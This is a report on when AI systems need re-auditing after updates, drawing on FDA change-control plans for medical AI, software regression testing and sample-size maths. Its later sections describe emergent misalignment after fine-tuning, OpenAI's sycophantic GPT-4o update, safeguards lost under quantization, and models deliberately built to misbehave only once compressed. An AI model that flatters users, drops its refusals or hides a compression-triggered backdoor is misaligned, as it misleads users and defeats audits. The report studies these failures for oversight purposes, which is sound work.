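| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
| Ventilator settings software | Re-training for patients with a particular condition, at particular sites | The same re-training, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
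| Shoulder ultrasound aid | Better detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some of the children it already serves |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of air around the lung as well |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection, if accuracy stays above a set level | Use in a new patient population, or with a different dose of the imaging drug |

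The FDA reads a plan strictly, as the ventilator example shows. The maker made exactly the change it had described but couldn't use the planned method for establishing the right answers, so the exemption no longer applied.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve under such a plan. The device helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly identifies). The protocol kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. It also required checking that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in any subgroup tested.

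### What a plan cannot cover

A plan can't change the intended use of the device. The FDA also thinks a plan should generally not change the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the maker offers the device for, because the agency would find most such changes hard to judge in advance. It allows narrow exceptions, such as use with an additional component. Each change must be meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the maker must be able to test it. The FDA may accept a change in the plan for one device and refuse the same change for a riskier one.

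Users and outside researchers may be able to see some of these changes. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe the updates already made. It also recommends that public summaries list the planned changes, the test methods and the required performance. Makers can withhold trade secrets.

### When an update fails, or the plan changes

If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The protocol should commit the maker to this in advance. But the maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would be a fair reason to retest. A claim that the test patients were unusual is harder to judge, and the maker is the first to judge it.

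Repeated testing can also let a poor update pass by luck. In the intensive-care example, a version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has about a 5% chance of passing. If a maker tests ten such versions on separate data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test data is also a problem, because developers learn which changes raise the score on that data. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

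If a manufacturer releases a significant change that departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court for an injunction. These penalties give manufacturers a reason to follow the plan, but only if the FDA would learn of a breach.

The maker can't loosen the plan without FDA review. The FDA expects almost any change to an authorised plan to need a new marketing submission, and it recommends that the maker mark the differences from the old version. If little else about the device has changed, the reviewers concentrate on the revised plan.

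### How many makers use these plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024. Twenty-eight of them (16.7%) had a change control plan, including 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US companies held 17 of the plans, and manufacturers in eight other countries held the rest.

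The count covers only one year's authorisations. It doesn't show what share of all AI devices on the market have a plan, or how many updates makers have released under one. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) put the total number of authorised AI devices at 1,250, most of them from earlier years, when plans were newer. Adoption is also a poor measure of safety. Measuring safety would require comparing faults after planned updates with faults after updates that the FDA reviewed individually.

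Some evidence suggests that requiring a review for every significant change discourages updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European device law, reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to keep the AI model fixed after launch. A fixed model can lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. An expensive review requirement therefore reduces the harm from bad updates but prolongs the harm from going without good ones. The cost model left out this second harm.

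### What remains periodic

Some device oversight still follows a schedule. Makers of devices with premarket approval usually report to the FDA every year, and these reports include the smaller changes that needed no supplement. Makers of cleared devices have no equivalent yearly report. If one of them wrongly decides that a change is minor, the FDA may not find out until an inspector reads the files or somebody reports an injury.

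FDA inspectors examine the maker's quality system, including its records of changes and the test results for each update made under a change control plan. Congress used to require the FDA to inspect makers of moderate- and high-risk devices every two years, but in 2017 it replaced this interval with a schedule based on risk. The FDA must refuse a plan submitted for premarket approval if the maker's methods or facilities don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can refuse only if the breach could create a serious risk to health.

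An inspection of the quality system isn't a re-audit of the AI model, though. An inspector can confirm that the maker ran the planned tests and kept the results without measuring how well the current version works in hospitals.

The FDA leaves most of that measurement to the maker. It expects makers to track injuries and performance as they release planned updates, and it asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. It sets no common interval for these checks, so the maker can propose re-training or performance tests by date, by amount of new data or after measured drift. The maker and the agency can combine reviews after specified changes with scheduled checks, but the schedule varies by device.

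The FDA has considered whether this is enough. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, according to Abram's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA said tests on past data and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

### How small approved changes add up

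A device can change a great deal through steps that each look minor. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, JAMA, 2014) reports that the FDA approved 77 original applications for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related devices between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements to them. The median was 50 supplements per original application. About 37% of the supplements altered the design or materials at least slightly. The 180-day supplement is a category for significant changes, but only 23% of those approved from 2010 to 2012 included new clinical data.

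Some of these changes turned out badly. In 2004, the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as a supplement. The wires tended to fracture, and Medtronic withdrew them in 2007. Rome and colleagues' figures show how far a device can move from its original evidence, but they didn't measure how often supplements made devices worse.

Whether an AI update needs a new review depends partly on which earlier version the maker compares it with. Suppose again that the intensive-care software starts at 90% sensitivity with a margin of three percentage points, and that each update loses two points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, every update would be within the margin, and sensitivity would fall to 80% after five updates. If the maker compared each version with the original, the second update would fall outside the margin,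 because its 86% sensitivity is below the limit of 87%. The FDA's advice to compare with both versions therefore guards against a slow decline, if the maker measures the quality that is declining.

The agency applies similar reasoning to ordinary software changes. In its 2017 guidance, it tells makers to compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version and to consider the combined effect of all changes since that clearance.

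The baseline can still change when the maker submits a new 510(k). The FDA wants a summary of any updates made under an authorised plan and of the device's current performance, but it doesn't plan to reassess whether those updates were adequate. Once it clears a new submission that includes them, the updated device can serve as a predicate for later submissions. A small loss in performance could therefore become part of the next baseline unless reviewers also compare the device with older versions.

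### Would such a plan work for a general-purpose assistant?

A change control plan relies on a bounded purpose, foreseeable changes and measurable acceptance criteria. A general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions, writes software and drafts contracts, clearly lacks a bounded purpose. If software for checking feeding tubes starts to detect another condition, it has left its intended use and the maker needs a new review. Almost no request to a general assistant falls outside its intended use, so a rule against leaving that use excludes almost nothing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that even medical devices built on generative AI may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and respond differently to similar prompts.

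The provider of a general assistant can foresee only some changes. It knows that it will replace the model, but may not know what the new model will be able to do. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the re-trained software unexpectedly learned to predict instability, and a new review followed because the maker wanted to claim this ability. But users of a general assistant can find and use a new ability whether or not the provider claims it. A company that builds on another company's model, like the employer with the hiring assistant, can foresee even less. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes the related criticism that plans for medical AI cover only changes that makers can anticipate at submission, although innovative systems often change in unforeseeable ways.

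A provider can set acceptance criteria for some of an assistant's work, such as whether computer code passes a test or a dose calculation is correct. Open-ended text is harder to check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with an older surgical risk calculator, which researchers could check against the recorded outcomes of 1.4 million patients. An AI system's answer to a medical question has no single correct version to compare it with. Clinicians can judge such answers, but they don't always agree. In one audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists applying the same guidelines reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

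One of several replies from defenders of the approach is to narrow the product. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers evaluating the final device in the form people will use, rather than only the underlying general model, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, gives the example of UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions. Narrowing works for bounded products built on general models, but it leaves unrestricted assistants without a plan.

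Another option is to test skills instead of every possible use, as medical schools do with doctors. The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten areas for testing, including whether a device recognises emergencies, stays within its role and admits uncertainty. After a change, the maker could retest these areas, and could use a change control plan to organise this. Where no single answer is correct, the maker could compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. This approach would give a general assistant measurable criteria, but only for the skills tested. Its provider would still need evidence that good test results predict good answers outside the test.

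Innolitics puts the most weight on monitoring after release. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one set of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It has proposed running a test set every night so the maker would notice if a supplier changed the model without warning. Innolitics would let a language model grade many of the answers. Engineers and radiologists would audit the grader against acceptance rates above 95%, and a second model would also check it.

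Evidence from Abou Mrad and colleagues casts doubt on that last step. Across eight designs, automated graders did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. A high agreement rate can hide this weakness. For example, a grader could agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes and still miss all five unsafe ones. Adding a second model may not help much, since graders from different companies can make the same errors. Monitoring also finds a harmful change only after people have been exposed to it, whereas a test before release can prevent the exposure.

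None of these replies is FDA policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for comments, open until 19 October 2026, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt the approaches described. Innolitics reports that the FDA also asks how to handle changes that a supplier makes to its model. One idea is for suppliers to describe their models in a confidential file and commit to giving notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, though, and the agency recognises that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose.

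When an automated grader has guided a change, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the kind of change. For a narrow, low-risk change, they would accept a comparison by assessors who don't know which version they are reading, followed by a monitored release. For a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse, they want a study in real clinical work before general use. Replacing the model behind a general assistant is about as broad as changes get. The provider can often restore the old model within hours, but that doesn't undo what people have already done on the new model's advice.

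## What does regression testing in software show about choosing what to retest?

Like auditors of AI systems, software engineers have to choose what to retest, and they do so many times a day. Any change to a program can cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before. To find regressions, engineers keep a test suite, a collection of inputs with the correct output for each, and run tests from it whenever the program changes.

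*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) compares two ways to retest software after a change. Engineers can rerun the whole test suite, called retest-all, or work out which tests the change could affect and run only those, called regression test selection. Selection saves money only if this analysis costs less than running the tests it leaves out. A partial re-audit of an AI system depends on the same kind of analysis, because the auditor has to know which earlier conclusions the change could not have affected.

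### When engineers can safely skip a test

Rothermel and Harrold judge a selection method partly by its inclusiveness. When a change alters the output of some tests, inclusiveness is the percentage of those tests that the method selects. If a change alters the output of eight tests and the method selects two of them, it is 25% inclusive. Inclusiveness resembles the caught share in the cost model, but it counts tests instead of harmful changes. A method is safe if it is 100% inclusive for every program, change and test suite.

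No general procedure can pick out exactly the tests whose output will differ. Safe methods therefore select a larger group: every test that runs new or altered code, or that used to run code someone has since deleted. Any other test goes through the same steps as before and gives the same output. This reasoning guarantees that engineers skip no test that could expose a fault, on three conditions:

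- The old version passed every test in the suite.
- Engineers can recognise obsolete tests, whose inputs or expected outputs are no longer right for the new version.
- Everything else that could influence the output, such as the machine, its memory and any outside services, is the same as in the earlier run. Rothermel and Harrold call this controlled regression testing.

Suppose the ordinary code around the hiring assistant has four functions. One extracts text from an application, one reads dates, one counts years of experience by calling the date reader, and one checks that the model's score is between one and ten. A programmer edits the date reader to also accept "03/21" for March 2021.

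| Test | Functions it runs | Run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text of a PDF | Text extractor | No |
| Read "March 2021" | Date reader | Yes |
| Add up two jobs to get five years | Experience counter, date reader | Yes |
| Reject a score of 11 | Score checker | No |
| Process a whole application, with a stored model reply | All four | Yes |

The employer runs three of the five tests. One of them covers the experience counter, which nobody edited but which depends on the date reader. This edit can't make the two skipped tests fail.

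The guarantee covers only the tests in the suite. If the new code reads "03/98" as March 2098 and no test includes a date from the 1990s, even running all five tests would miss the fault. The guarantee also fails if the programmer installs a new PDF library on the same day, because the text extractor might then stop working even though nobody edited it.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), also by Rothermel and Harrold, presents an algorithm and proves that it is safe under controlled regression testing. The algorithm follows the old and new versions of a program in parallel until their statements differ, then selects every test that reached that point. In one example, a programmer changes a function that calculates averages, adding one line and wrongly deleting another. The algorithm selects two of the three tests, one of which many earlier methods would have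 left out.

It is difficult to work out what depends on what in real programs. In Python, a program may not determine which function a name refers to until it runs. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, therefore assume that a name could refer to anything with that name, then discard links for which they find no evidence. They tested their tool on 500 changes to ten Python projects. It skipped 70% of test files on average, cut testing time by 46% and selected every affected test for 99.6% of the changes. An earlier tool did so for 76.6%, missing at least one affected test in 117 of the 500 changes.

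Wang and colleagues also built a stricter tool that selects a test if any file it depends on has changed. Their reported improvement over this tool suggests that it skipped only about 7% of test files. Full safety can therefore take nearly as much work as retesting everything, even for ordinary code.

### Selection and scheduled runs at Facebook and Google

Large companies give up the strict guarantee and measure how much they miss. At Facebook, a change to the mobile code could affect around 10,000 tests according to the dependency map, but almost 99.9% of the tests selected this way passed. In *Predictive Test Selection*, Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues (2018) trained a model on three months of results to predict which tests would fail. Its inputs included each test's recent failure rate, how often people had edited the changed files, and the number of dependency links between those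 files and the test.

Facebook then ran fewer than a third of the tests on the dependency map and halved the computing cost of testing changes. It still caught over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because one failed test is enough to expose a faulty change. Neither figure includes faults that no existing test could detect.

Facebook measured what its test selection missed by running every dependent test, at off-peak hours, on a sample of close to a quarter of all changes. Each week it retrained the selection model and checked it on recent results. An AI company that audits only after triggers can't know what share of problems its triggers catch. It could estimate this share by occasionally auditing a random sample of changes that set off no trigger.

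Facebook also ran all its tests on the latest version of the code every few hours, and it based releases only on versions that had passed. These scheduled runs found some faults that the selection had missed, but many more that came from combining changes that had each passed separately. For the hiring assistant, the new model in March and the new prompt in May might each pass a narrow test and still work badly together.

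Testing individual changes also took roughly ten times as much computing as the scheduled full runs, because Facebook repeated it for every change. Machalica and colleagues say the main purpose of testing each change was to alert programmers to mistakes quickly, since the full runs already protected the released product. A full AI audit costs far more than a few hours of computing, so an AI company can't copy Facebook's timetable.

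*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a codebase that received a change every second on average, too many to test one by one. Google grouped the changes and ran the tests that depended on any of them, typically every 45 minutes at busy times. Of 5.5 million tests affected by changes over a month, only about 63,000 ever failed. Tests more than ten dependency links away from a change rarely broke.

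By 2025, the full runs took so long that programmers often waited one to two hours to learn of a fault. In *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) added smaller runs about every 20 minutes, using a model to choose the tests most likely to have newly broken. These runs found 85% of faulty changes with a quarter of the tests, and the median time to detect a fault fell from 107 minutes to 37. The full runs continued, to catch faults the smaller runs missed.

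Running a random quarter of the tests found 56% of the faulty changes, because a bad change often breaks many tests at once. An auditor who doesn't know what an update changed could find broad damage by rerunning a random sample of old tests, but would easily miss a narrow fault.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that failure frequency is a good guide for choosing tests but can't identify tests that newly fail. A list of audit triggers drawn only from past AI incidents would have the same weakness.

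### Why the guarantee does not carry over to a neural network

A neural network has no comparable map from its parts to its behaviours. It typically uses a large share of its weights for every answer, and further training usually adjusts many of them at once. Under Rothermel and Harrold's rule, practically every test then counts as running altered code, so safe selection means running the whole suite. Comparing the internals of two models may suggest what to retest, but it doesn't prove that an update left a behaviour unchanged.

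The other conditions fail too. The old model probably didn't pass every test, and an open-ended question may have no single correct answer. The same input can also give different outputs, because many systems choose each token, or unit of text, partly at random. Providers can turn this off by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software, notes that results can still vary with how the provider batches requests.

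An agent takes several steps and uses tools, so a small difference early on can lead to a different series of actions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this with flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on another even though the program hasn't changed. At Facebook, flaky failures outnumbered real ones by about four to one. Facebook reran each failed test up to ten times and treated the failure as real only if every attempt failed. This would be a poor rule for an AI system, because how often it fails is part of the result. A model that gives dangerous advice on one attempt in ten would nearly always pass.

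Engineers can restore some control when they test the code around a model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record what the model and tools returned during an agent's failed run. They then run new code, replaying some of those replies and making the other calls live. In six recorded failures with simulated model calls, their tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code and on code with harmless changes. But if the recorded replies come from the old model, such a test can't show how a new model would behave.

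After a change to the hiring assistant's system layer, the employer can therefore sometimes rerun only some of the tests. If the employer edits one tool, it can start with the tests that use that tool, though a new tool description might lead the model to use the tool in other cases. The system prompt accompanies every application, so editing it affects every test.

Testing one component can also give a misleading picture of the whole system. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a company replaces its retriever, the component that finds relevant passages. On one set of questions, an older keyword-based retriever ranked a relevant passage in its top ten results for 6,484 questions. A newer neural retriever lost the relevant passage for 143 of them, but only 24 of those answers went from right to wrong, because the model had already answered the other 119 incorrectly. In a comparison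 sample of the same size, about nine answers also went from right to wrong. An auditor who checked only the retriever would have seen many losses that didn't matter and missed some wrong answers.

### Negative flips and unchanged averages

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the employer tests two versions of the hiring assistant on 1,000 past applications for which a panel has agreed on the right score:

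| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Both versions are right 90% of the time, so the average shows no change, but the new version gets 50 cases wrong that the old one got right. At the same averages, there could be as many as 100 of these negative flips. If all 50 negative flips were among 100 applicants with foreign degrees, and none of the newly correct cases were, the update would have seriously harmed that group.

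Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides negative flips by all items, which gives 5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items the old model got right, which gives 5.6%. The gap is much wider when the old model is weak. If it had been right on only 200 items, 50 negative flips would be 5% by the first method and 25% by the second, so anyone setting an acceptance criterion has to specify the method.

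*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found that negative flips occur in image classifiers even if engineers start from the old model and train it a little further. In one experiment, the rate was higher on training images than on held-out images. An update can also make a model lose resistance to attack on particular inputs, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). A short review in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) says developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one or by combining several models.

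For now, a tester has to run the items again after an update. Predicting which answers the update will spoil and retesting only those would take much less work, but *No Universal Signal* tested signals available when a model answers and found none that worked universally. An auditor should keep the result for every item, since nobody can calculate negative flips from the average scores before and after the update.

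Random variation produces negative flips even without an update. If a system answers a question correctly on 90% of attempts, two runs of the same version will be right the first time and wrong the second 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Running the old version twice gives a baseline rate of negative flips to compare with the rate after an update.

McNemar's test, a common statistical check, compares the numbers of negative and positive flips. In the hiring example it would find no difference, because there are 50 of each. The test also treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between runs. For this reason, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* repeated some of its experiments.

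### Regression tests for language models and agents

When companies were starting to build on other firms' language models, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) pointed out in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that providers often updated these models silently. A case study on detecting toxic comments showed that an update could reduce performance and change which prompt worked best. They argued that regression testing had to change for language models because correctness is harder to define, small changes in wording matter, and outputs vary.

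More recent work borrows methods that don't need one exact answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends several, including metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as expected. The auditor's paired applications are an example, because the auditor can tell that the two scores should agree without knowing the right score.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. An agent has regressed if its success rate has fallen by more than a set margin, and the verdict is inconclusive if there are too few runs to tell. He estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs of each task. For 50 tasks at $5–15 a run, one check would cost $25,000–75,000.

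100 runs are enough under the standard one-sided formula if the tester already knows the old success rate was 90%. If the tester must also measure the old rate, each version needs about 210 runs.

To reduce the cost, Bhardwaj proposes making fewer runs of agents whose behaviour varies little, analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of paying for new ones, and using a sequential test, which examines the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. In his experiments, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. He also summarises each run's tools, steps and output structure as a "behavioural fingerprint". Comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. A fingerprint can change without the result getting worse, so a change works better as a reason to investigate than as an audit finding. The evidence is limited.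 He evaluated his own tool on three scenarios, and his 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each, so the tasks were probably much simpler than those in his cost estimate.

### How many prompts it takes to detect a change

Suppose an update raises the hiring assistant's rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%. If the employer tests each version on 200 applications, it should expect about two errors from the old version and four from the new one, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

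If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which checks for both rises and falls. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so a fifth of such tests would miss it. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300.

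| Failure rate before and after the update | Prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |

Detecting a doubling in the failure rate takes about ten times as many prompts when the failure is ten times rarer. Collecting 4,600 answers may be affordable for single model calls with automatic grading. At Bhardwaj's $5–15 per run, 4,600 complex agent runs would cost $23,000–69,000 and test for only one kind of failure.

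An auditor who tests 20 behaviours separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of prompts required from 2,300 to about 4,400.

Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that failed before the update fails again, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, reusing the prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

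Repeating prompts is a poor substitute for collecting more of them. Running 100 prompts 23 times each also gives 2,300 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 2,300 answers provide about as much information as one answer to each of 190 independent prompts.

A test can easily miss very rare failures. If 2,300 prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), which would mean six or seven failures a year for an employer with 5,000 applications a year. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 20% chance of appearing in the test. Google's engineers had a similar problem when they checked the tool that confirms which change caused a fault. After examining more than 250 cases by hand, they estimated its accuracy at 99.2% but thought they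 would need at least 5,000 cases to measure it properly.

Auditors need fewer prompts if they choose ones that provoke the failure more often. If hidden instructions fool the old assistant in 20% of a set of difficult applications and the new one in 40%, about 80 applications per version are enough to detect the difference. A targeted test this small is practical after each update, while a scheduled audit can use a much larger sample of ordinary cases. But the targeted test covers only failures that somebody has thought to provoke, and it doesn't show how often they happen in normal use.

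## Which deliberate changes have altered how AI systems behave?

Researchers have changed one part of an AI system at a time, such as its training or its system prompt, and measured what else changed in its behaviour. AI companies have also explained which of their own changes caused public failures. Both kinds of evidence can be used to test two simple rules for re-auditing. One requires a new audit after any change to the weights, and the other only after further training that uses more than a set amount of computing.

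### Further training

Developers adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can weaken the model's safeguards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, among others, in which fine-tuned models stopped refusing some harmful requests, even when the training examples were few or harmless. Rim and colleagues later estimated that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in dense models, which use all their weights for every answer.

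In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The measured rate depended heavily on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

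Both figures come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code. They also fine-tuned each model on secure code, so that any difference between the two versions would reflect the content of the code rather than further training itself. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

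Misalignment also rose in GPT-4o, by 13 percentage points on these sentences and by 23 points on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 public models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one run but not the other, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. An auditor therefore can't tell from a description of the training whether a model's behaviour has changed, and has to test the model.

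The training data mattered too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. This was partly to be expected, because many of the test sentences concern harm to people, which is close to what the models had learned. Seven of the 12 also did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is better evidence that the damage spread beyond the training topic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41% and cut its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%.

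Retesting only one quality can miss damage to another. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases of either misalignment or reduced truthfulness, and only five involved both. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had got worse. But Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between runs, like the variation Schreiber and Goldstein saw.

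These changes in behavior took very little training. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples in about 40 steps, and in one run DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after the eighth step. A compute threshold for repeating an audit that is high enough to exclude routine adjustments would also exclude training on this scale.

Developers can often prevent this misalignment by stopping training earlier. In five of the seven affected runs on code, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were teaching. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three repair methods that developers use in practice. All three reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A repaired model can therefore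 pass the test that exposed the original problem and still misbehave in use.

Few companies would deliberately train a product on insecure code or reckless advice. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no emergent misalignment. These experiments show what a small amount of training can do, but not what ordinary product updates usually do.

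### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary product update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update involved reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a new source of scores, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

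OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive.

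By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit, made within hours, also changed the behaviour of a product with a very large number of users.

A rule triggered by any change to the weights would have required a re-audit before this launch. A compute threshold probably would not have, because OpenAI was adjusting an existing model. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. An auditor who only repeated OpenAI's tests would have passed the update. To catch the problem, an auditor would have needed to test for sycophancy or give more weight to the testers' unease.

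### Compression to lower precision

According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), studies disagree on whether quantization makes chat models more or less safe, and the direction of the effect varies with the model and the method. Individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

The quality checks that engineers normally run after compressing a model can miss safety problems. One such check is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which compressed models lost their safeguards while their perplexity remained good. It also cites a study in which compression restored as much as 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained models to forget.

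*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses 320 harmful requests to test a form of compression that leaves the model's weights unchanged. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in its KV cache, and an operator can save memory by storing these results less precisely. The table covers the requests that the model refused at the normal 16-bit precision and gives the share it answered after compression.

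| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |

Any test shows the damage from compressing a model to 2 bits, but averages can hide the damage at 4 bits. Mixtral refused 120 of the 320 requests before compression and 123 afterwards, so it looks very slightly safer. But it answered 19 requests it had previously refused, and refused 22 it had previously answered. Some of these changes may be random variation.

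The models in the table are much smaller than those behind the leading commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to the larger models. Still, the range from 0.4% to 20% at the same precision is a good reason not to give 4-bit compression a general exemption from retesting. A rule that requires retesting only when the weights change would also miss cache compression.

An attacker could also exploit compression. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. A buyer running the quantized version of such a model would learn very little about it from an audit of the full-precision version.

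### System prompts

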